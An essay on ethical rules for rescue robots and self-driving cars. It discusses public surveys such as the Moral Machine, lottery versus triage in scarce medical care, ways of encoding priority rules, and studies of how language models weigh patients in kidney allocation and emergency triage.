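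These preferences hardly depended on who was answering. Almost 493,000 visitors also filled in a questionnaire about their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. When the researchers split them into two groups by any one of these characteristics, both groups had the same preference on all nine factors.

Preferences differed more between countries. Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found that they formed three clusters. The Western cluster includes North America and much of Europe, the Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists mainly of Latin America and places with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was strongest in the Southern cluster and much weaker in the Eastern cluster than in the other two. It also tended to be weaker in collectivist cultures,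 which emphasize respect for older people.

*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) lists the scores of four countries from the project's website:

| Preference | United States | Mexico | Japan | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparing the young | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Sparing more people | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.21 |

The website scores the 117 countries it ranks from 0 for the weakest preference to 1 for the strongest. Japan's score of 0.00 therefore means that its respondents cared less about numbers than respondents in any other ranked country. It doesn't mean that they didn't care, so it wouldn't justify programming a robot for Japan to ignore numbers.

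People also prefer to save the young when no car is involved. *Who would you save?* describes a study in which 253 children aged 5 to 10, and their mothers, made life-or-death choices between two people who differed in age and sex. Even the youngest children did not value all lives equally. Older children put younger people first more often, perhaps because they better understood that old people have less time left. If so, the children were thinking about the years of life a rescue would gain, and counting those years made saving Sarah worth only about 1.6 times as much as saving Spooner.

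### Offering a third choice

Visitors to the Moral Machine could not say that age should be irrelevant. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) suspect that this created much of the apparent preference for treating people unequally. They imagine a survey that forces people to choose between killing a Black person and killing a white one. The totals might reveal a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants cars to choose whom to kill by race.

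One survey asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain which of two groups a car should save, such as children or the elderly. Some had to choose one group, while others could also choose to "treat the lives of children and elderly people equally". Among those with only two options, 96% saved the children. Among those with the third option, 77% chose equal treatment and 22% saved the children. The difference was even greater for gender. Of those who had to choose, 88% saved women, but 98% of those who could choose equal treatment did so.

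Awad and colleagues replied to Bigman and Gray that the wording had made equal treatment too attractive, because it was the only option that did not mention killing. They argued that it would be equally accurate to say the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". In a second study, Bigman and Gray had already used a more neutral option, in which the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. This wording reduced support for ignoring age to 61%, still a majority, and raised support for saving children to 39%.

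The reply also used unpublished data from the Moral Machine. After their 13 dilemmas, some visitors could move a slider for each factor to show how much it should matter. The midpoint of the age slider meant the car should treat young and old alike. Among the 585,531 visitors who moved at least one slider, the preference for saving the young remained strong. For gender and fitness, the most common answer was equal treatment. Visitors also chose equal treatment for social status, though their choices in the dilemmas had favoured people of higher status.

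These sliders are an imperfect test because each started at a position based on the visitor's earlier choices. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* suggests that visitors may have been reluctant to contradict themselves. But they did contradict themselves about social status, so this reluctance cannot fully explain their answers. Many probably did think a car should favour children.

"Equal treatment" is also vague, since a car that ignores age must still take one path or the other. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, later replaced the phrase with specific instructions. They asked 102 people about a car that must run over either a child or an elderly person, a doctor or a homeless person, or a man or a woman. The third option was for the car to stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between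 the two kinds of victim.

Participants chose the impartial option 90% of the time for gender and 74% of the time for social status, but only 41% of the time for age. In the other 59% of cases they saved the child. The sample was small, and the different wording makes it hard to compare with the earlier studies, but the range of answers about age is striking:

| Study | Impartial option | Chose to save the young | Chose the impartial option |
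|---|---|---|---|
| Bigman and Gray, study 1 | None | 96% | |
| Bigman and Gray, study 1 | Treat both equally | 22% | 77% |
| Bigman and Gray, study 2 | Ignore personal features | 39% | 61% |
| Paulo and colleagues | Stay on course, choose at random or alternate | 59% | 41% |

A pollster could report that either a large majority or a small minority wants machines to put children first, depending on how the question was worded. Hardly anyone in these studies wanted to save the old instead. People disagreed about whether the car should favour the young or ignore age.

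Participants liked some impartial rules more than others. Averaged over the three dilemmas, 76% chose the impartial option when it meant staying on course, 67% when it meant choosing at random and 61% when it meant alternating. Staying on course may appeal to people because nobody has to decide to kill someone. But this rule doesn't help a rescuer, since a robot that did nothing at the river would let both Spooner and Sarah drown. The nearest equivalent might be to swim to the closer car.

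Other research supports the idea that people dislike deliberate selection. Paulo and colleagues cite experiments by Julian De Freitas and Mina Cikara in which people were more outraged by cars that deliberately killed members of one group than by cars that killed at random. Paulo and colleagues think people wanted the car to ignore personal characteristics, and a random choice was the only option that did so. They doubt that randomness itself appealed to people.

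People are much more willing to decide by how many lives can be saved than by whose lives they are. In Bigman and Gray's second study, 82% wanted the car to save more people rather than fewer, and 18% wanted it to treat the two groups equally. Those 18% may not share Taurek's view, because they may not have realized what their answer implied. If treating the groups equally meant tossing a coin, the car would save the smaller group half the time, and almost nobody chose saving the smaller group when it was a separate option.

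Bigman and Gray also asked 993 Americans to choose between two cars. One car's decisions depended only on features of the situation, such as the number of people at risk, while the other's also depended on age, gender and status. About 90% preferred the first car. However, the question combined age with gender and status, so someone who wanted to protect children but objected to favouring the rich would probably have rejected the second car.

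### Certain deaths and uncertain odds

The Moral Machine told visitors exactly who would die. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that this was unrealistic and say they left out uncertainty to keep the project manageable. This omission is the most serious gap in the data for comparing survival odds.

In *What do we want driverless cars to do in unavoidable fatal crashes?*, published in The Conversation, the philosophers Seth Lazar and Colin Klein illustrate the problem with a car that must choose between a 10% chance of killing a child and a 50% chance of killing a pensioner. The Moral Machine shows that people would rather spare the child if both deaths were certain, but it doesn't show how much more they care about the child. A car that minimizes expected harm should put the pensioner at risk only if the child's death would be more than five times as bad as the pensioner's.

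The same problem arises in the river case, where Sarah's life would have to count for about 4.09 times as much as Spooner's to justify saving her first. Visitors who spared the young 75% of the time would have made the same choices whether they thought a child's life mattered ten times as much as an old person's or only slightly more.

A survey could measure this weight by gradually lowering the child's chance of survival until respondents switched to the adult. If the adult's chance is 45%, someone who switches when the child's chance falls to 30% gives the child a weight of 1.5, and someone who switches only at 11% gives a weight of about four.

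Repeating the question with different odds for the adult would also show what kind of rule people follow. Someone who weights the child's life four times as heavily as the adult's should switch when the child's chance is about 11% if the adult's is 45%, and 22.5% if the adult's is 90%. Someone who agrees with Spooner that 11% is "more than enough" might instead have a fixed minimum in mind and switch at the same point both times.

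Researchers have begun to ask about risk instead of certain death. In *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021) ran four experiments in which they asked people to program their own car to save either its driver or five pedestrians. Most saved the pedestrians, but the perceived risk of injury affected their choices. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2024) showed a representative sample of Germans interactive pictures of everyday traffic and asked how a self-driving car should move. Participants wanted the car to do more than avoid collisions, and would accept some risk to themselves to benefit other road users.

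People therefore seem to take odds into account when a survey includes them. In the British ventilator survey, some respondents favoured even a 51% chance over a 49% one, but those odds are too close together to show what people would do at 45% and 11%.

Another common criticism is that visitors to the Moral Machine chose to take part. Awad and colleagues accept that their sample may not represent each country's population and say it probably resembles internet users interested in driverless cars. But when Bigman and Gray gave more representative samples in Britain and the United States only two options, the answers closely matched the Moral Machine's global results. In those two countries at least, the options offered seem to have distorted the results more than self-selection did.

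Jaques (2019) rejects the whole approach, arguing in *Why the moral machine is a monster* that the trolley problem misstates the question self-driving cars raise. One reason to agree is that a manufacturer must choose a policy for thousands of cars in advance, whereas a survey respondent judges a single crash. A policy of hitting old people would affect every old person who crosses a road, including those no car ever hits.

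An unrealistic case can still be informative when researchers compare it with a similar one, as in Foot's pair of jeep cases. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* defends the Moral Machine on similar grounds, but adds that the design might need small changes for this defence to work.

### Who should get scarce treatment?

Surveys about medicine often ask how to choose people as well as whom to choose. *Lottery or Triage?* (Thomas, Roope and colleagues, 2026) asked 15,380 people in 14 countries to consider a clinic with 1,000 nurses and 500 doses of COVID-19 vaccine. Half of the respondents read that the clinic would draw names from a container. The other half read that independent doctors would study the nurses' medical histories and pick the 500 who would benefit most. Respondents then rated how appropriate the method they had read about was, from 0 to 100.

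People rated the lottery 37 on average and the committee 61. Each person saw only one method, so nobody rated the lottery lower because the committee was listed beside it, as could have happened in earlier surveys.

| Country | Lottery | Expert committee |
|---|---|---|
| Chile | 21 | 51 |
| France | 22 | 54 |
| United Kingdom | 34 | 66 |
| United States | 50 | 64 |
| China | 61 | 69 |
| India | 62 | 70 |

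The committee had the higher average in all 14 countries, though the difference was not statistically significant in China, India and Uganda. Many people held stronger views than the averages suggest. The most common score for the lottery was 0 in most countries, but 100 in India. Across the whole sample, the lottery's average score was 50 among people on the political right and 28 among people on the left.

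This experiment compared two procedures without mentioning anyone's odds of survival, so a respondent who disliked the lottery might still toss a coin between patients with chances of 49% and 51%. The description may also have made the committee sound too capable. Thomas and colleagues note that doctors might not be able to tell which 500 nurses would benefit most, and that respondents who knew this might have seen less difference between the methods. This concern is serious because SOFA predicted deaths from COVID-19 so badly.

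Other surveys also found little support for random selection. Thomas and colleagues cite one in which 515 people ranked eight principles for sharing scarce resources. Saving the most lives and treating the sickest first ranked highest, and lotteries ranked last. Random selection had the least support in a Korean survey, and people in Portugal considered lotteries the least fair method. In German-speaking Switzerland, the public liked lotteries less than bioethicists did.

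The two most popular principles in the ranking conflict when the sickest patient is also the least likely to survive. People who rank lotteries low might still accept them as tie-breakers, which is how Emanuel and colleagues proposed to use them.

In experiments that Thomas and colleagues describe, Dutch university students decided which of two patients would get the only free hospital bed. Both patients would die without treatment, and the students could pick one or toss a coin. Most students said the patients were equally deserving, and 36% thought a coin toss would be fair, but only 17% chose to toss one. The others picked a patient, including many who had said that both were equally deserving.

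These answers may be consistent. On Doggett's reading of Taurek, a rescuer who is permitted to save either person can just pick one. But a student who picks must be responding to something, even if it is only which patient the question mentioned first. A hospital that let its doctors choose this way could repeatedly favour the same kind of patient without anyone having decided that it should.

People also disagree about how many factors doctors should consider. Edmond Awad, who led the Moral Machine study, later surveyed people in many countries about how to allocate ventilators. According to Thomas and colleagues, opinion was polarized between one large group that wanted doctors to use all the available triage criteria and another that wanted no triage, only a lottery or a queue. A compromise such as a weighted lottery might therefore please neither group, even if it matched the average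 answer.

Approving of a method in a survey is also different from accepting it after losing out. Thomas and colleagues cite research finding that people passed over for a vaccine were 22% more likely to refuse it later if a lottery had decided than if the method was unspecified. They were even more likely to refuse if they had lost out to certain priority groups, such as high-risk people living in group housing. So a lottery may be unpopular as a policy yet cause less resentment among the people who lose than giving priority to some groups does.

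The crash surveys and the medical surveys seem to conflict. Many people want a car to ignore who its victims are, but they prefer doctors who study each patient to a lottery that ignores every difference between patients. Foot's distinction between injuring people and failing to aid them could explain this. A simpler explanation could be that the crash surveys asked about age, gender and status, while the vaccine survey asked about medical benefit, which people may find more acceptable as a reason in either setting.

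### Judging machines and people

Spooner blames the robot for a choice he thinks no human would have made. Surveys have tested whether people expect different things of machines than of humans.

One early finding suggests that people expect machines to save the greater number. According to *Where is morality on wheels?* (Xu, Sengar and colleagues, 2025), Bertram Malle and colleagues found in 2015 that people were more likely to blame a machine than a human for not making the utilitarian choice, which in these dilemmas usually means sacrificing one person to save several. People might therefore blame a robot more than a human rescuer for leaving Spooner to go to the girl, who had an 11% chance of survival. But sacrificing somebody is different from choosing whom to rescue, so the finding may not apply to the river rescue.

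People may also be less willing to apply the utilitarian standard when they are at risk themselves. Xu and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which respondents generally approved of self-driving cars that made utilitarian choices but were reluctant to own one. Krügel and Uhl, by contrast, found that Germans would accept some risk for the sake of others, though a small risk in everyday traffic is much easier to accept than a car that might sacrifice its owner.

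More recently, researchers have asked whether a machine should make the choice at all. Dong, You and Li (2025), in *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas*, gave 254 people a dilemma about sacrificing pedestrians and 269 people one about sacrificing the driver. In both experiments, participants preferred to leave the decision to a human driver rather than an AI.

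People who say they prefer a human rescuer may still think that robots should follow the same rule as humans. They might think that both should go to the person with better odds, but trust only a human to recognize an unusual case. Someone else who states the same preference might trust the robot completely but want it to follow a different rule, because they believe that only a human may put a child first out of compassion.

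Malle's respondents were judging machines that hardly any of them had encountered, whereas by 2026 more than a billion people use AI. People's expectations may have changed, so answers from 2015 are weak evidence of what they would tolerate from a rescue robot today.

### What a majority can justify

In *The Immoral Machine* (2019), John Harris accuses the Moral Machine researchers of "breathtakingly reckless assumptions" about cars, morality and the law. According to *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, he compares the project to finding out whether the world is flat by asking people which answer they would prefer. He also complains that the website collected instant, uninformed reactions, as if morality were a computer game. A letter to *Nature* by Dewitt, Fischhoff and Sahlin (2019) makes a similar objection in its title, *'Moral machine' experiment is no basis for policymaking*.

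The researchers told policymakers not to treat the data as conclusive evidence of what society wants, let alone of what it should want. But they called the preference for sparing the young a possible building block for machine ethics, which is hard to justify when the strength of that preference depends so much on the options offered.

Harris's alternative also has a weakness. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* cites a study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, who found no level of philosophical expertise that made moral judgments less sensitive to the order or wording of cases. So if ordinary people's reactions are unreliable, philosophers' first reactions deserve no special trust either. Their arguments may still deserve more weight than a poll, because other people can examine the premises and say which one they reject.

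A majority's preference is an especially weak justification when it favours the majority itself. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* describes a hypothetical population that is 70% elderly and votes to save the elderly before the young. The vote would be evidence of what old people want, but the young could fairly object that the voters were judging their own case.

Survey answers are better evidence about how people will react. Awad and colleagues expect a strong backlash the first time a self-driving car sacrifices children, and the surveys support that prediction even if the public would have approved of an age-blind rule beforehand. If a rescue robot went to whoever had the better odds, its makers should expect the same anger after a case like Sarah's. They would need to explain the rule in advance, but the anger alone would not prove the rule wrong.

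The surveys also count against Spooner's belief that every human being would have known what to do. Many people would favour a child over an adult with the same chance of survival, but many others would ignore age. The surveys do not show how many would still choose the child if her chance were a quarter of the adult's.

Even if nearly everyone would have chosen Sarah, Spooner's family would not have to accept that as a reason. The Conversation describes a hypothetical driver who defends her actions in a crash by saying that other people share her view. Her victim's relatives would want to know why those people held that view, and a poll that records only clicks doesn't include their reasons.

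## What do AI systems choose, and how can a norm be built into them?

In 2014 the roboticist Alan Winfield, of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, published an experiment with robots the size of hockey pucks. Some of them stood in for people and wandered towards a hole. Another, called the A-robot after Asimov, followed a simple version of his first law, which required it to move into the path of anyone about to fall in. When one "person" was in danger, the A-robot saved them every time. When two were in danger, it often saved one, usually whichever was slightly closer, and sometimes moved fast enough to save both. But in almost half of these trials it wavered between the two, and both fell in.

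Under the rule, the A-robot had a reason to go to each of them but no way to choose between them. Even a coin toss would probably have saved one of the two if the robot had stuck to the result. Sticking to it matters because survival odds change during a rescue. If two people have similar odds, a robot that recalculates every second may keep turning back, and one that tosses a new coin every second will turn back about half the time.

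### Writing the rule

A designer can settle such conflicts by giving each person a weighted score, applying criteria in a strict order, forbidding the robot to use certain facts, or having it draw lots when the odds are close. Small details of each method can change whom the robot saves from the river.

A weighted score turns every relevant fact into points. Suppose the robot scores people by their survival gain in percentage points and adds a bonus for children. Spooner scores 45 and Sarah scores 11 plus the bonus, so any bonus above 34 sends the robot to her. But a bonus of 35 would also send it to a child with no chance of survival, who would score 35, instead of an adult with a 34% chance. The robot can avoid this by multiplying a child's survival gain instead of adding a bonus. With a multiplier of 4.1, Sarah still scores higher than Spooner, by 45.1 to 45, but a child whom nobody can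 save scores zero.

Under a strict order, the second criterion counts only when the first produces a tie. If the rule is "children first, then better odds", the robot goes to Sarah, and would do so even if her chance were one in a thousand and Spooner's were 99%. If the rule is "better odds first, then children", it goes to Spooner, and age would hardly ever matter because exact ties are so rare. Designers can create more ties by sorting the odds into bands. With two bands, above and below 50%, Spooner and Sarah fall in the same one, so the robot goes to Sarah. With four bands of 25 points each, it goes to Spooner. The width of a band can therefore decide how much a child's age counts, even if the designer chose that width only for convenience.

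A designer who forbids the use of age has to decide where the ban applies, because age can affect both the weight given to a life and the predicted odds of survival. The designer might stop the robot from giving children extra weight but still let it use age to predict survival. The odds would then stay at 45% for Spooner and 11% for Sarah, and the robot would go to Spooner. A stricter ban would remove age from the prediction as well. The robot would then have to estimate Sarah's chance without being told she was a child, although it could largely infer this from her height and weight. Removing age can also make predictions worse, as it did for COVID-19 patients. Under either ban, the robot would still need another rule for choosing whom to save.

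If the robot draws lots only for chances within ten percentage points of each other, it goes to Spooner, since the gap is 34.

| Rule | Robot goes to | What would reverse or change this |
|---|---|---|
| Add 35 points for a child | Sarah | A bonus below 34 points |
| Double a child's survival gain | Spooner | A multiplier above 4.09 |
| Children first, then better odds | Sarah | No change in the odds |
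| Better odds first, then children | Spooner | Exactly equal odds |
| Odds in two bands, then children | Sarah | Narrower bands |
| Better odds, with age forbidden | Spooner | New estimates that put Sarah ahead |
| Lottery within ten points, otherwise better odds | Spooner | A gap of ten points or less |

An advantage of all these rules is that people can read them before the robot enters the water. Other researchers prefer to have machines learn a norm from examples. Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, and Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, did this with a toy robot called Nao that reminded patients to take their medicine. They gave it cases in which bioethicists had settled conflicts between a patient's wishes and the patient's health, and a learning algorithm searched these for patterns to use in new cases. The drawback is that nobody writes down the resulting rule. The same is true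 of language models on a far larger scale, so researchers have to infer their priorities by giving them choices.

### Nine models and one kidney

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, gave nine language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 14 choices from an earlier survey of people. Each choice was between two patients who needed the same kidney. Patients differed in age, how much they drank before their diagnosis and how many family members depended on them. In nine of the choices, the patients differed in only one of these ways. Each model made all 14 choices 60 times.

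People picked the less popular patient 17.3% of the time. The rate was between 0.2% and 6.2% for the eight models with published figures. At the lower end, Llama 3.3 70B departed from the usual choice twice in 840 answers. These figures seem to measure how much the answers varied, not how well the models agreed with people. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, gave fairly steady answers but favoured patients with fewer dependents, while most people favoured those with more.

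A second experiment tested how models combine several facts. It used eight patient profiles, which varied by age (30 or 70), drinking (rare or frequent) and health (healthy or in remission from skin cancer). Dickerson and colleagues compared every profile with every other, using 289 people and 30 runs of each model. People generally put age ahead of drinking, but some combinations made them choose differently. For example, they might pass over a younger patient who drank frequently and had had cancer. Two DeepSeek models chose the younger patient regardless of the other facts, while Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the lighter drinker regardless of the other facts. These four models behaved as if they were following a strict order of criteria, although nobody had given them one.

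If the DeepSeek pattern carried over to rescue, a robot running one of those models would go to Sarah whatever the odds of survival. But the experiment didn't specify the patients' chances of survival, so it can't show whether a 34-point gap in those chances would have outweighed age.

In a third set of cases, people and models agreed when one patient had the stronger claim on every criterion. When the criteria conflicted, most models chose differently from the human majority in several cases. The models gave relatively more weight to the years a transplant would add and the hours a patient would work afterwards, while people gave more to time on the waiting list. On this evidence, the models' choices were closer than the public's to a rule that counts life-years.

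Dickerson and colleagues also offered the option of flipping a coin. People used it across most of the choices, but the models hardly ever did. Replacing the coin flip with "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models.

Training on human answers partly changed this. The researchers trained four small open models on the first 30 of 40 choices made by each of 132 people, then tested whether the models could predict the other ten. The best model, Qwen 3 14B, improved its accuracy from 58% to 77% when it had to pick a patient, and from 45% to 66% when it could also choose to flip a coin. The models could not be expected to reach 100%, because people disagreed and the models were not told whose answer they were predicting.

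The trained models did flip coins, but more than 60% of their flips came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than three-quarters of the cases where the person had flipped. A decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions, did about as well as the best language model, scoring 78% and 64%. If the aim is to copy how a population trades off three facts, a hospital may as well use the tree, because doctors and patients can read it.

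These models date from 2024 and 2025, and their successors behave so differently in one respect that relying on the older models would lead to the wrong conclusion.

### When newer models choose at random

In August 2026, three of the same researchers returned to kidney allocation in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026). They tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and ran seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations. This time the two patients were identical except that one had a history of smoking, heavy drinking or drug abuse. That patient had since stopped, was unlikely to relapse and had the same prospects as the other.

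Among people, 67.6% gave the kidney to the patient without the harmful habit, 3.2% gave it to the other patient and the rest chose at random. The models chose at random 82.6% of the time. Models and people rated the patient with the habit almost equally responsible for it, averaging 4.43 and 4.42 on a five-point scale. But the models rated it much more unfair to decide on the basis of responsibility, at 5.6 out of 7 compared with 3.9 for people. In their written reasoning, models that chose at random usually acknowledged the patient's responsibility, then set it aside for the sake of equal treatment.

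The exceptions included Llama 4 Scout, which almost always chose the patient without the habit and never chose at random, and GPT-5.4-mini, which gave the kidney to the patient with the habit in about a fifth of trials.

One set of models almost never left the choice to chance, while a later set usually did. Differences in wording explain little of this gap. When Hosseini and colleagues replaced "decide randomly" with "flip a coin" for five of the models, the share choosing that option fell only from 79% to 74%.

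The surrounding questions explain more. The main experiment gave a model many similar cases in one conversation, along with questions about responsibility and fairness. When the researchers asked each question separately, random choices fell from 83% to 64%. That is a large drop for a change unrelated to the patients, though most choices were still random.

Hosseini and colleagues think the main reason is how the patients differed. In the first study they differed in age, health or dependents, which many people accept as reasons to choose. In the second, they differed only in blame. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because some pairs in the first study differed only in how much they used to drink, and the models picked the lighter drinker. Perhaps the models treated heavy drinking as a sign that the transplant would do less good, an inference the second study ruled out by giving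 both patients the same prospects. Newer models may also give less weight to drinking. Only Llama 3.3 70B appears in both studies, so the results can't separate these explanations. Testing the newer models on the original 14 choices would help.

If the researchers' explanation is right, the newer models roughly follow the 2020 recommendations of Emanuel and colleagues, who wanted hospitals to choose at random between patients with similar prognoses. On this point, the models are closer to published medical ethics than the public is. This doesn't imply that they would choose at random between Spooner and Sarah, whose chances of survival were far from equal.

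When a model answers "decide randomly", someone still has to draw lots. The model should not do it, because research cited by Dickerson and colleagues found that language models are poor at making random choices. A separate program could make the draw and keep a record that patients' families can check.

### Priorities nobody wrote down

Models that give the same answer every time must be weighing things in some consistent way, and two studies from 2026 tried to recover the weights. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, wrote 50 medical dilemmas with two defensible answers each. In one, a doctor must decide whether to protect a psychiatric patient from harm by holding them against their will. The researchers recorded whether each option promoted or violated four values: respect for the patient's wishes (autonomy), doing good, avoiding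 harm, and justice. Someone who keeps choosing the option that respects patients' wishes, even when it violates other values, gets a high weight for autonomy.

They put the dilemmas to 25 American doctors and 12 models, asking each model about each dilemma ten times. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of the doctors chose the same option. A typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases, and it was no less consistent where doctors were split. In its explanations, it usually mentioned values on both sides before choosing one.

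Consistency can be good, because a patient's chance of getting a ventilator should not depend on which doctor is on duty. Every written protocol aims to prevent that. But Chandak and colleagues warn that one model used everywhere would give every patient the same debatable judgment, whereas a patient who disagrees with a doctor can ask for a second opinion.

The weights of eight models fell within the range of the individual doctors. The other four (GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro) gave autonomy between 6% and 13% of the total weight, compared with 44% for the doctors as a group. The exact figures are uncertain, since the top value stayed the same for only six of the 12 models when other doctors relabelled the cases. The ordering of models by distance from the doctors was mostly stable, however. The doctors were also volunteers, mainly from academic hospitals.

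A low weight for autonomy could matter in the river case. Spooner wanted the robot to save Sarah. Doctors normally let a competent adult refuse treatment, and a robot that respected Spooner's wishes could have gone to Sarah without deciding whether children come first or how much the odds matter. It would have had only seconds to judge whether a man trapped in a sinking car was competent to give up his life. Still, Spooner's wishes may be the simplest reason to go to Sarah, and a robot that gave autonomy very little weight would overlook them.

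*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) examines a single weight in more detail. Software that advises patients whether to go to an emergency department can miss an emergency or send someone who did not need to go. The weight, *r*, is the loss from a missed emergency, where an unnecessary visit counts as a loss of 1. If the chance of an emergency is *p*, keeping the patient at home has an expected loss of *pr*, and sending them has an expected loss of 1 − *p*. Sending them is better whenever *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *r*).

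Two doctors who agree that a patient has a 12% chance of an emergency could still give opposite advice if they use different values of *r*. If a missed emergency is ten times as bad as a wasted visit, the threshold is about 9% and the patient should go. If it is five times as bad, the threshold is about 17% and the patient should stay at home.

An earlier study found that ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, sent only 48% of patients with clear emergencies to hospital. Yamin and colleagues could not test the service, so they asked GPT-5-mini, the model it reportedly used, for the probability of an emergency in each case and, separately, for its advice. They did the same with five other models. All the models they compared on the clear cases ranked patients well, with AUCs of 0.95 to 0.99. The researchers conclude that much of the problem lay in an unstated preference for avoiding unnecessary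 visits rather than in medical ignorance. When they told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as serious as an unnecessary visit, the share of emergencies it caught rose by about 50%.

If the instruction changed only the model's priorities, a lower threshold for recommending a visit should have increased both necessary and unnecessary visits, yet unnecessary visits did not increase. The researchers also acknowledge that the original advice must have been inconsistent with the model's own probabilities. The evidence on clear emergencies is limited because each case came in 16 versions, so the 64 emergencies appear to be variations on only four medical situations. A larger set, which also counted borderline cases as emergencies, gave a similar but weaker result.

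Models given no instructions varied widely in their implied value of *r*, and the same model's value changed with how much reasoning it did. A hospital could therefore change its policy on missed emergencies, without anyone proposing it, by switching to a newer model or paying for more reasoning.

Stating the ratio helped some models more than others. GPT and DeepSeek models with reasoning switched on followed it closely. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted in the right direction, but less than the researchers had asked, and GPT-5-mini barely changed when it used minimal reasoning. Yamin and colleagues did not test choices between patients, but a model that only partly followed a stated ratio could choose a different patient than the designer intended. If a designer told a model to count a child's survival as five times as important as an adult's, the robot should go to Sarah, by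 0.55 to 0.45. If the model acted as though the weight were three, it would go to Spooner, and the designer might not notice until after a rescue.

A weight can also give the wrong result when the probabilities are poorly calibrated, as they were for most of these models. If a model put Spooner's chance at 90% and Sarah's at 80%, a weight of 1.2 for children would be enough to send the robot to Sarah, though the true odds require a far larger one. For triage, Yamin and colleagues suggest that a hospital have its doctors review a sample of local cases and then set the threshold that gives the balance of errors they want. The hospital can apply that threshold in ordinary code, outside the model. A rescue robot could be built the same way, with one component estimating the odds and another applying a weight that people have chosen and can inspect.

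### Telling a model which value to follow

Much of the research on steering models in triage uses the test cases from *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024). Each case describes a medical emergency and offers several decisions, each labeled high or low on some value. The test is easy because the designers made these labels obvious to a human reader.

Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues (2025), in *ALIGN*, built a system that steers models through these cases. The cases cover six values:

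- **Protocol focus:** following the rules even when an exception looks sensible.
- **Fairness:** treating people alike whatever their identity, group or past actions.
- **Risk aversion:** preferring a more predictable outcome, even if it is somewhat worse on average.
- **Continuing care:** staying with current patients instead of switching to new ones.
- **Moral desert:** favouring patients who behaved well or were not to blame for their injuries.
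- **Utilitarianism:** trying to save the most people.

ALIGN begins the prompt with a paragraph that describes the chosen value and asks the model to decide accordingly. It does not retrain the model. In one case, a car has hit a thief and a person who tried to stop the theft, and the thief is more badly hurt. Without special instructions, the model Mistral 7B chose to treat the thief first because of the severity of the injuries. When the prompt began with a paragraph asking for a strong emphasis on moral desert, it chose to treat the other person first, citing that person's "moral merit".

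The score is the percentage of cases in which a model's decision fitted the value it was told to follow. Unsteered models scored almost exactly 50%, presumably because each case counts once with a high target and once with a low one, and a model that never changes its answer can match only one. With the added paragraph, four models averaged between 66% and 75%. The larger version of Kaleido, a model built to judge how human values bear on a situation, reached 83%.

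That is a real effect for one paragraph of text, but it is far too unreliable for a rescue. When told to follow utilitarianism, or to do the reverse, the four prompted models made the intended choice only 64% to 74% of the time. These models are small or old, and newer ones may do better, as the later emergency study suggests. *DecisionFlow* (2025) applied another method to the same triage task, again with a description of a high or low level of each value.

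High utilitarianism would send the robot to Spooner, and none of the six values would reliably send it to Sarah. Low utilitarianism only gives less weight to saving the most people, without specifying what should get more. The list includes neither priority to the young nor priority to the worst off, so someone who shared Spooner's view would have to write a new value and new cases to test it. ALIGN also steers towards only one value at a time, but most people who want children to come first would still want the robot to consider the odds.

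### Machines that decide like a particular medic

ALIGN grew out of a DARPA programme called In the Moment. According to *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024), the programme aims to build algorithms for battlefield triage that share the decision-making attributes of trusted humans. At the launch, DARPA (2022) planned to show triage professionals decisions from a human, an ordinary algorithm and an algorithm matched to human attributes, without revealing which was which. It would then ask the professionals which of the three they would let make the decision.

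*Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, by Kitware, one of the contractors, describes how a later version of the software chooses. The language model used to make the decision, but now it only rates how strongly each option reflects an attribute, and a simple formula picks the option whose rating is closest to the target. Suppose a medic scores 0.8 out of 1 for favouring patients who were not to blame. If the model rates treating the victim of an attack first at 0.9 and treating the attacker first at 0.2, the ratings are 0.1 and 0.6 away from the medic's score, so the software treats the victim first. This is again a weighted rule, but a language model supplies the ratings, and people have to trust those even though they can check the formula.

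*Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, a set of undated slides by McVay, de Visser and colleagues on the programme's evaluation team, reports results from 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics. The team first measured how each participant weighed patients' moral responsibility for the situation, whether patients belonged to the participant's own unit, the participant's own safety, and whether to search for more casualties or stay with the current ones. The participants then judged decisions by an AI matched to them, an unmatched baseline and an AI set to differ from them as much as possible.

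When they had to choose, the medics preferred to delegate to the matched AI over the baseline 85% of the time, which meets the target Kitware gives for the programme's second phase. Trust also rose with similarity, but the correlation was weak, at about 0.23, so similarity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in trust.

The participants' questionnaire answers also predicted how they behaved in a virtual-reality disaster, including the order in which they treated casualties. This matters because people do not always act on the values they report, so software matched only to a questionnaire might copy priorities that a medic does not follow in practice.

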